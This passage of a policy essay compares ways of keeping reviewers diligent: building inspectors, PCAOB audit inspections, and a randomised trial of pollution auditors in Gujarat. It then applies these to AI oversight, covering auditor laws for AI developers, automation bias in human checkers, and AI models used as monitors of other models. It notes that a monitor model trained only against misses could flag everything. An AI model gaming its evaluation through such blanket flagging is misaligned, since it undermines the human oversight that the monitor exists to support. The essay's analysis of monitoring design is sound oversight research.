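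These declarations resemble an engineer's seal, but they cover more of the people who could cause a defect. A correct waterproofing design can still fail if the builder leaves out a layer. The Act also made it easier for owners to sue over negligent work, including work on many existing buildings. Another law passed in 2020 gave the regulator the power to inspect sites and stop people from moving into seriously defective buildings.

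The state has surveyed the managers who run apartment blocks for their owners. Of the recent buildings in the survey, 39 per cent had serious defects in 2021 and 53 per cent did in 2023.

The increase could have occurred even if the declarations worked. An apartment block takes years to design and build, so most buildings in the 2023 survey were probably designed before the new rules. Managers may also have found or reported more defects, because the reforms drew attention to them and gave owners a better chance of compensation. Suppose that 60 per cent of buildings had serious defects in both years. If managers knew about the defects in 65 per cent of these buildings in 2021 and 88 per cent in 2023, the survey results would be 39 and 53 per cent with no change in building quality.

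A later fall would be just as hard to attribute to the declarations. Designers may become more careful because they sign personally, fear lawsuits or face more frequent inspections. A slowdown in construction could also give builders more time for each job. Researchers could partly separate the effects of the reforms from those of general changes in the industry by comparing apartments with buildings that the new rules did not yet cover. They would also need independent inspections of a random sample, since managers can report only the defects they know about.

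### Registered inspectors in England

England tightened the rules for people who check building work after the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in London in 2017. Under the Building Safety Act 2022, building inspectors have had to register individually with the Building Safety Regulator since April 2024, although some had a few extra months to complete a competence assessment. They can work unsupervised only on the kinds of buildings they have shown they are competent to inspect.

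This reform addresses one of the problems in Miami, where an unqualified firm checked a complex bridge. It can work only if the register is accurate and people consult it, and neither was true of the Florida qualification system. Registration also does not guarantee enough time for a proper check, and a competent inspector can still overlook a missing fire barrier on a rushed visit.

Fire deaths are too rare and depend on too many other things to show quickly whether inspectors have improved. Inspectors' decisions would provide data sooner. But inspectors might reject more plans merely because they have become more cautious, so someone would have to re-examine a sample of both rejected and approved plans.

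## Inspection and discipline compared with lawsuits

Re-examining a sample of finished reviews can show whether reviewers have improved. It can also lead them to improve, because reviewers who know that an inspector may check their work, and that they will be penalised for a poor result, have a reason to be careful even if no error is ever discovered. A lawsuit, by contrast, requires a missed error, a loss, a victim who finds out and a lawyer willing to take the case.

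### A smaller penalty that comes more often

In the earlier example with six possible checks, the first check cost $20,000 and lowered the chance of a miss by 5 percentage points, and only one miss in 20 ended in a payment. Skipping the check therefore led to a payment in one case in 400. Suppose an inspector instead re-examines one review in ten and penalises anyone who skipped the check.

| Invented figures | Lawsuit | Inspection |
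|---|---|---|
| Chance that skipping the first check leads to a penalty | 1 in 400 | 1 in 10 |
| Penalty that makes the check worth its $20,000 cost | $8m | $200,000 |

A $200,000 penalty is just large enough to work when it follows an inspection, though it would be far too small as damages in a lawsuit. Many reviewers could lose that much in earnings if their firm stopped promoting them, whereas few could pay $8m in damages.

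The inspector's penalty also depends less on luck. A competent inspector is unlikely to penalise a careful auditor whose client collapses, but can penalise a careless one even if the client's accounts happened to be right. The penalty can come sooner too, because an inspector doesn't have to wait for the error to surface. The calculation assumes, however, that the inspector always notices the missing check. If the inspector noticed it only one time in four, the penalty would have to be $800,000.

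### How the PCAOB inspects an audit firm

More than 1,600 audit firms around the world are registered with the PCAOB, according to its investor bulletin of November 2025 (PCAOB (2025)). The PCAOB inspects firms every year if they regularly audit more than 100 listed companies, and most others at least once every three years, according to its *Inspection Procedures*.

Inspectors first choose which audits to examine and which parts of them. They pick some at random and others because of risks such as the client's industry or its business in emerging markets. The firm has no input into the choice, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021). Inspectors generally choose the most recently completed audits. U.S. federal law (*15 USC 7214*) also lets them choose an audit that is already the subject of a lawsuit.

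For each part they have chosen, such as the audit of a company's revenue, the inspectors read the team's working papers and interview its members. If they think the team did too little, they discuss the problem with the firm and may ask for more documents. If that doesn't satisfy them, they set out the apparent deficiency in a written comment form. They also assess the firm's quality control, the system of training, supervision and internal checks meant to keep all its audits up to standard.

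The PCAOB then publishes a report on the deficiencies it found in individual audits. A second part of the report, with criticisms of the firm's quality control, stays private if the firm fixes the problems within a year. Tysiac's *PCAOB gives audit committees guidance on inspections of audit firms* describes how clients' audit committees can ask the firm what it is doing about these problems.

The PCAOB can issue a critical report, which is not a formal punishment, and can separately fine auditors or stop them from auditing listed companies. But suspending a large firm can leave its clients without an auditor, as happened with ChuoAoyama in Japan.

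### Auditors whom the inspectors could not reach

The PCAOB is supposed to inspect every auditor of a US-listed company, so a comparison group is hard to find. Foreign companies with US-listed shares provide one, because some governments refuse to let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors in countries that allowed inspections with auditors in countries that barred them. Audits were better where inspectors had access, whether or not the country had its own audit regulator.

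All these companies sell shares in the United States, so American securities law covers both groups, although investors may find it harder to collect damages in some countries than in others. A government that keeps inspectors out may also be lax about company accounts in general. Among other things, the study covered going-concern opinions and weaknesses in companies' internal controls. Auditors can report more of both by objecting more readily, so part of the improvement may be extra caution.

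Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied companies in 55 countries that had no US listing but used auditors registered with the PCAOB. Their audits improved after the PCAOB first inspected the auditor, beyond what the threat of inspection had already achieved. Fear of being caught can't easily explain this, because the PCAOB doesn't inspect these audits. The result looks more like learning, since a firm that changed its training or methods after an inspection would improve these audits too.

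Inspections also seem to have improved American audits of internal controls, the procedures that prevent errors in a company's accounts, such as requiring a second person to approve large payments. Auditors of many US companies have to give an opinion on these controls. DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, concluded that inspections improved these audits by getting audit firms to correct their procedures. They also saw several reasons why inspections might have failed. Inspectors don't choose audits at random, so the faults they find may not be typical of the firm. Fixing those faults may also lead to higher fees and more adverse opinions, either of which can prompt a client to dismiss its auditor. Some of the improvement could have occurred anyway, if inspectors had caught firms in an unusually bad year.

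### When auditors face both inspectors and lawsuits

A bad inspection can help investors who want to sue an audit firm. Christensen, Lundstrom and Newton (2021), in *Does the Disclosure of PCAOB Inspection Findings Increase Audit Firms' Litigation Exposure?*, found that more lawsuits followed when an inspection report described deficient audits. According to the University of Kansas' *Inspection reports expose audit firms to litigation, study finds* (2020), the reports matter once an event such as a bankruptcy has given investors grounds to sue, because lawyers think the reports strengthen their case. Inspections therefore put pressure on audit firms partly by raising their risk of being sued.

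Lawsuits seem to matter less to auditors who already face heavy pressure from inspectors. In *Do PCAOB Inspections Change the Effect of Litigation Risk on Audit Quality?*, Chen, Moul and Reffett (2025) analysed 34,559 company-years from 2005 to 2019. They measured regulatory risk by the deficiencies inspectors had found, and litigation risk by lawsuits against auditors and companies. Audits were better where either risk was higher, but litigation risk made less difference where regulatory risk was high. The pattern was similar for restatements, audit fees and the tendency to report small profits. These results also fit a 2019 survey by Westermann and colleagues, in which auditors were increasingly concerned about regulators rather than lawsuits.

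The example with six checks suggests why. Each further check saves the reviewer less in damages than the one before, so lawsuits have less effect if inspections have already led the reviewer to do two checks. The evidence is not conclusive, though. Critical inspections also encourage lawsuits, which makes the two risks hard to separate, and firms with many deficiencies had more room to improve.

If the finding is right, older research may overstate what a change in liability would do today. The Reform Act of 1995 and the restrictions in California and New Jersey all came before the PCAOB existed, when lawsuits made up a larger share of the pressure on auditors.

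### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The strongest evidence on re-examining reviewers' work comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there likely to pollute heavily have had to submit an environmental audit every year. The auditors visit each plant three times a year, sample its waste water and chimney gases, and report the readings to the state's pollution regulator.

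Before the trial, the regulator could already strike off auditors who filed false reports, but it hardly ever checked their work. Plants chose and paid their own auditors, so an auditor known for lenient reports could expect more business. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost around 40,000. Many auditors evidently did not take all the samples.

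Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to it for 2009 and 2010.

| | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
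| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Back-checks | None until a research sample late in the second year | A random 20 per cent of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year |

For a back-check, staff from an engineering college arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same place. In the second year, the quarter of auditors with the least accurate readings received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter received 40,000, and the more accurate half received 52,500.

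The late back-checks at ordinary plants showed how unreliable the old system was. Auditors had reported 93 per cent of these plants as within the legal limit for particles in chimney gases, but 59 per cent of the back-check readings exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the back-check readings. An invented reading in that range makes a plant look compliant but not suspiciously clean.

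Under the new system, 39 per cent of auditors' particle readings still lay just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of back-checks, so some false reporting continued. But across all pollutants, ordinary auditors had reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the back-checks justified, and the new system reduced this gap to about 5 points.

This is better evidence of diligence than a count of warnings. On average, the auditors still reported slightly fewer violations than the back-checks found, whereas they might have reported more if they had only become more cautious. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system, so the change was not simply due to honest firms replacing dishonest ones.

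Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, with most of the reduction in waste water pollution. The estimate is sensitive to a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the most extreme readings are given less weight.

The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. The regulator seldom threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity for slightly exceeding a limit, but took such action in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. The worst polluters therefore had the most to lose from accurate reports. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the new system produced benefits worth $7,300 per plant and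 cost $1,300.

### Which part of the reform worked

The trial can't show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them. There were too few plants to test each change separately, and some of the changes would probably not have worked alone. With back-checks but no random assignment, plants could still have rewarded lenient auditors by hiring them again. With random assignment but no increase in the fee, auditors would not have been paid enough to cover the cost of taking samples. Without back-checks, they could have taken a higher fee and done no more work.

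There are some clues outside the randomised comparison that the accuracy bonus and back-checks both mattered. Reported pollution under the new system had been falling, but it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to ordinary plants when pay for accuracy began. The bonus is a likely reason, though auditors had also just learned how far off their first-year readings were by seeing the accuracy formula applied to them, and the researchers had reassigned plants to auditors. Auditors who had recently had a back-check also became more accurate at ordinary plants, where they hadn't expected to be checked.

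American regulators have adopted only part of this package. The PCAOB re-examines audits, but companies still choose and pay their auditors. Assigning auditors at random would also cost more in accounting, because a new auditor needs time to learn a company's books. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in such cases.

### What inspectors can miss

A second technician can check a chimney measurement by repeating it. PCAOB inspectors, by contrast, rely mainly on working papers and interviews, so an audit team can improve its inspection result by keeping better records without looking harder for errors. Only about 5 per cent of the deficient audits inspectors found up to 2021 led to a restatement. Many of the others may have been poor work on accounts that happened to be right, but some may only have been badly documented.

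When inspectors choose which audits to inspect based on risk, they look where errors are most likely, but auditors may be able to predict which of their work won't be inspected, as already happens with large firms' internal inspections. Auditors in Gujarat could not make such predictions because the back-checks were random.

Results from risk-based samples are also hard to compare over time. In August 2026, *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* (Cohn, 2026) reported better results at the six largest US audit firms. Their audits may have improved, but inspectors may also have chosen easier ones or judged them less strictly. In a speech in June, the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, acknowledged the limits of a "non-statistical sample" (*PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*).

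Inspection is also easier to weaken than the right to sue. Restricting lawsuits usually takes a new law or a court ruling, whereas officials can weaken inspection by cutting a budget or appointing less demanding inspectors.

### The PCAOB in late 2026

The PCAOB still registers audit firms, sets auditing standards, inspects firms and disciplines auditors, but the SEC appoints its board and approves its budget. In January 2026 the SEC approved a budget of $362.1m, 9.4 per cent less than the year before, and cut the chairman's pay by 52 per cent. That month it also appointed Logothetis, who had spent forty years at EY, and three other new board members. His experience should help him recognise a poor audit, though it could also make him more sympathetic to the firms.

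Logothetis wants inspectors to concentrate on firms' quality control and use individual audits mainly to test whether it works. They would still examine audit files, and according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026), they might examine more of them. Another speech, the PCAOB's *Confidence in the Capital Markets*, urged the board not to abandon its existing reviews of individual audits before considering whether these had done the most to improve quality. The Gujarat trial somewhat supports that view, because it tested checks on individual pieces of work. The improvement in audits that the PCAOB never inspected favours Logothetis's approach, since it suggests that firms changed their general methods.

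In June 2026 the board proposed dropping several quality-control rules adopted in 2024 (Corso, 2026, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). One of them required the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality control. Removing this independent check is a risk if inspectors are to rely more on firms' quality-control systems. The board updated its plans for new standards and rules after a public consultation (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period*, 1 October).

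Discipline may also shift from the PCAOB to the SEC. The PCAOB must keep its cases confidential until it settles or decides them, and the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, said in March that audit firms drag them out to delay publicity. A disciplinary penalty can therefore come years after the audit, as damages can. The SEC, which can make its cases public earlier, has begun hiring for a new group to investigate auditors. The National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) speculates that this group will become the main enforcer, although the SEC has not said so.

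## What the evidence means for AI oversight

Large AI companies will soon need outside auditors. Other people check AI output, and AI models can also check other models' work. The research on professional reviewers applies best to the auditors, who have money and a reputation to lose. It applies partly to people who check AI output and hardly at all to models.

### Auditors of AI companies

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers. The bill, SB 315, passed the House by 110 votes to none and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the audits start on 1 January 2028 and apply to companies with annual revenue above $500m that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

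Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to cause more than 50 deaths or $1bn of damage in one incident. Every year an auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and checks whether it has met the Act's requirements, which include following its own framework. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the models are safe. Developers set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so a developer with a lax framework could pass the audit.

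The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as factories did in Gujarat when pollution auditors filed false reports. Auditors will also have few clients. An auditor with five developers paying equal fees would lose a fifth of those fees if one left, whereas Enron provided only about 1 per cent of Arthur Andersen's revenue.

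The lead auditor must sign the report, which also lists everyone who worked on the audit. Studies of audit partners suggest that naming people has little effect by itself. Naming them might matter more if clients could see which auditors had overlooked problems, but Illinois makes this difficult. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, but the public can't request these reports, and the state's annual summary will contain only anonymous totals. Officials could check whether an incident followed a favourable audit, but a company choosing an auditor usually couldn't.

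Illinois can fine a developer up to $1m for a first violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company the audit rule covers. The Act sets no penalty for a careless auditor and gives victims no new right to sue, though it leaves existing legal rights in place. It is unclear whether those rights would let a third party harmed by a model sue the auditor for negligence, since states disagree even about who can sue a financial auditor.

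California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. Under one of them, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), anyone who audits an AI system's controls for compliance with state law must register from 2029. Applicants list any certifications they hold and describe their methods, but they don't have to pass an exam. The auditor must sign the report, but the auditor can be a corporation, so the signature need not identify the person who led the work.

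AB 1405 also bars auditors from evaluating their own work or seeking a job with the client during an audit. An earlier version would have stopped them from joining the client for a year afterwards. Under AB 1405, audit firms also can't punish employees who report violations to the authorities. That protection could matter in a case like Andersen's, where the firm apparently sidelined an expert who objected to Enron's accounts.

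The other Californian law, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Developers don't have to hire one, but if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

A good audit result could make a court less likely to blame a developer, which gives developers a reason to pay for an audit. The injured person's lawyer can attack a superficial audit, so a developer may want one that will stand up to questioning. If courts gave every audit the same weight, developers would do best to buy the cheapest and most lenient one.

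The European Union supervises its assessors more closely. Under the AI Act, governments designate organisations called notified bodies to assess high-risk AI systems. National authorities must assess and monitor these bodies, according to the European Commission's *Article 28*. According to its *Article 37*, the Commission can investigate a body's competence and, if the national government fails to act, suspend or withdraw its designation.

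| Law | How an auditor qualifies | What the auditor can lose under it | Checks on the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Shows competence, without official approval | Nothing specified | None specified |
| California AB 1405 | Registers, without an exam | Registration | Investigation after a complaint |
| California SB 813 | Meets state criteria, not yet written | Designation | Annual report on its methods |
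| EU AI Act | Gets approval from a national authority | Designation | Monitoring by that authority |

The European Commission's *Article 31* also requires notified bodies to carry "appropriate" liability insurance, unless their government takes on the liability. Insurance lets a small firm pay for more of the harm it causes, but it makes the firm more careful only if the insurer charges careless firms more. British insurers found this difficult even with years of data on financial auditors, and AI auditing has hardly any record of claims.

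Entry rules may be more useful now than they will be later. Licensing helped most when it led untrained midwives to learn the basics, and a new profession like AI oversight probably includes some people who lack basic skills. A long general course would be harder to justify for people who already know how to test a model.

Lawsuits are poorly suited to the disasters that concern Illinois. An audit firm with $50m can pay only a twentieth of a $1bn loss. Disasters may also be too rare to reveal which auditors are careless. If ten developers each had a 1 per cent chance of a disaster in any year, there would be about one disaster a decade.

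Audits can be re-examined without waiting for a disaster. The Gujarat trial showed that back-checks, combined with random assignment, central payment and pay for accuracy, can make auditors more truthful. Suppose an AI audit includes 50 tests and the auditor invents the results of five. A second team that repeats ten tests chosen at random has a 69 per cent chance of including at least one invented result. Repeating all 50 tests in one audit out of five would take the same amount of work on average, but the team would have only a 20 per cent chance of examining that audit.

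Some AI tests are easier to repeat than a financial audit because a second team can put the same questions to the same model, provided the developer has kept that exact version. Answers can still vary between runs. Assessing internal controls takes more judgement, so inspectors would depend partly on the auditor's records, as in a financial audit. California requires registered auditors to keep their records for ten years. Illinois lets developers restrict note-taking and stop auditors from copying or removing documents. These restrictions protect secrets but could leave inspectors with little to examine unless they also worked at the developer's offices.

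Illinois could go further and choose the auditors itself. From 2027 it will charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the law, and it could collect audit fees in the same way. It could then assign auditors at random, perhaps for several years at a time. It would need a pool of auditors with enough technical skill.

### People who check AI output

A programmer may approve code that an AI system wrote, and a radiologist may read a scan that software has already marked. Such reviewers can rely on the software instead of checking the work themselves, a habit that psychologists call automation bias. It leads to omission errors, where someone overlooks a problem because the software gave no warning, and commission errors, where someone follows the software's bad advice despite evidence against it.

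Making people accountable doesn't reliably stop them from relying too much on automation. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly scenarios in which they could miss problems the automation failed to report or follow it when it was wrong. The accountability the researchers imposed did not significantly change the pilots' performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable seemed to do better, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

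Other experiments have been more encouraging. In a thesis on accountability and automation, Wilkins cites Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) as evidence that accountability can improve performance. Wilkins also cites research by Tetlock in which accountability reduced some biases and led people to think in more complex ways. But most research on accountability is about how people deal with each other, and Wilkins found surprisingly little about people working with machines.

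The pilots may have responded weakly because they already felt responsible for flying safely. Naming audit partners may have had little effect in the United States for a similar reason. Extra accountability could have more effect on someone who approves hundreds of AI answers a day and never learns what came of them.

Legal risk could even make people less willing to disagree with the software. In the earlier example, a radiologist who expected a missed cancer to cost $10,000 and a callback to cost $5 would call back up to 2,000 healthy women to find one more cancer. If the AI's finding stays on file, and jurors blame a radiologist more for ignoring a correct warning and less for missing something the software also missed, the radiologist has more reason to call back women the software flags and less reason to call back those it doesn't.

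| Invented figures | Expected cost of a missed cancer | Healthy women worth calling back to find one more cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI finding on file | $10,000 | 2,000 |
| AI marked the scan as suspicious | $20,000 | 4,000 |
| AI marked the scan as clear | $5,000 | 1,000 |

In both cases, the radiologist now has a financial reason to lean towards the AI's answer. Agreeing makes sense to the extent that the AI is accurate. But hospitals want a human check partly to catch the AI's mistakes. This incentive weakens that check without making anyone look harder at the scan.

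Researchers can test how people respond to AI errors by showing them deliberately wrong results. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) describes a pilot study in which six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They had no AI results the first time and sham results the other three times, including eight false warnings and four false all-clears. The researchers also varied whether the radiologists believed the AI's results would be saved, so the design can separate the effect of bad advice from the effect of having that advice on record.

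A hospital would need more than four false all-clears to judge its own staff. If six radiologists each read four such cases, a session gives only 24 readings, so one extra miss changes the miss rate by about four percentage points.

Employers can use the same method in everyday work. Suppose someone checks 1,000 AI answers a week, and the employer adds 20 with known errors. If the checker catches 80 of the 100 flawed answers planted over five weeks, the estimated detection rate is 80 per cent, with a standard error of four percentage points. The employer should also count how often the checker rejects answers known to be sound, because otherwise the easiest way to raise the detection rate is to reject more answers.

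Planted errors have to resemble real ones. If checkers can recognise the planted errors, they may concentrate on those, just as audit teams concentrate on the audits they expect their firm to inspect. Checkers also need enough time. The firm that reviewed the Miami footbridge for a reduced fee left the joints out of its review. A checker with ten seconds per answer can't investigate more thoroughly to avoid a penalty, and may approve fewer answers instead.

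### AI models that review other models

An AI model has no assets, licence or career to lose, so of the methods used to keep human reviewers diligent, only selection, measurement and re-checking also work on a model. A designer can compare several models on cases with known answers, choose the best, and keep checking a random sample of its decisions. The company that runs the model can still be sued or lose customers, which gives it a reason to do this testing properly.

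A prompt can threaten a model with punishment or promise it a reward, but the model loses or gains nothing when the task ends. The wording might still change its answers. To find out whether a threat helps, a designer should run the same cases with and without it, repeat them enough times to allow for random variation, and compare both missed faults and false alarms. If the model catches more faults but also flags many more sound outputs, the threat may only have lowered its threshold for flagging. A result for one model and one wording may not hold for others.

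Penalising only missed faults, in training or when choosing a model, could produce the same defensive caution seen in people. At the extreme, a model could avoid every penalty by flagging everything. The next table shows a less obvious case, in which two models review 1,000 outputs, 50 of them faulty.

| Invented figures | Model A | Model B | Model A with a lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs caught (of 50) | 40 | 45 | 45 |
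| Sound outputs flagged (of 950) | 19 | 190 | 51 |
| d′ | 2.9 | 2.1 | 2.9 |

A designer who counted only misses would choose model B, although model A is better at telling faulty outputs from sound ones. With a lower threshold, A would catch as many faults as B with about a quarter of the false alarms. Nearly half of A's flags would be real faults, compared with about a fifth of B's. This matters if people have to examine everything the model flags, because staff who keep finding nothing wrong may stop taking the warnings seriously.

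The penalties should instead reflect how much harm each kind of error does, as in the earlier calculation for auditors' warnings.

Running the same model again is a weak check because it may repeat its mistakes. Florida required the second firm to verify the Miami footbridge by its own methods for much the same reason. If two models each miss 10 per cent of faults and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 per cent of faults get past both, but if they miss the same faults, 10 per cent do. A different model may still have learned from similar data, so people should check some of the outputs themselves.

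Human checks of an AI reviewer should include outputs that the model approved, since checking only the flagged ones can't reveal a miss. This takes a lot of work when faults are rare. At its original threshold, model A approved 941 outputs, of which ten were faulty, so a person would have to examine about 94 approved outputs for each miss they found. Planting faults can measure the miss rate with far less work, but only for the kinds of fault that someone has thought to plant.
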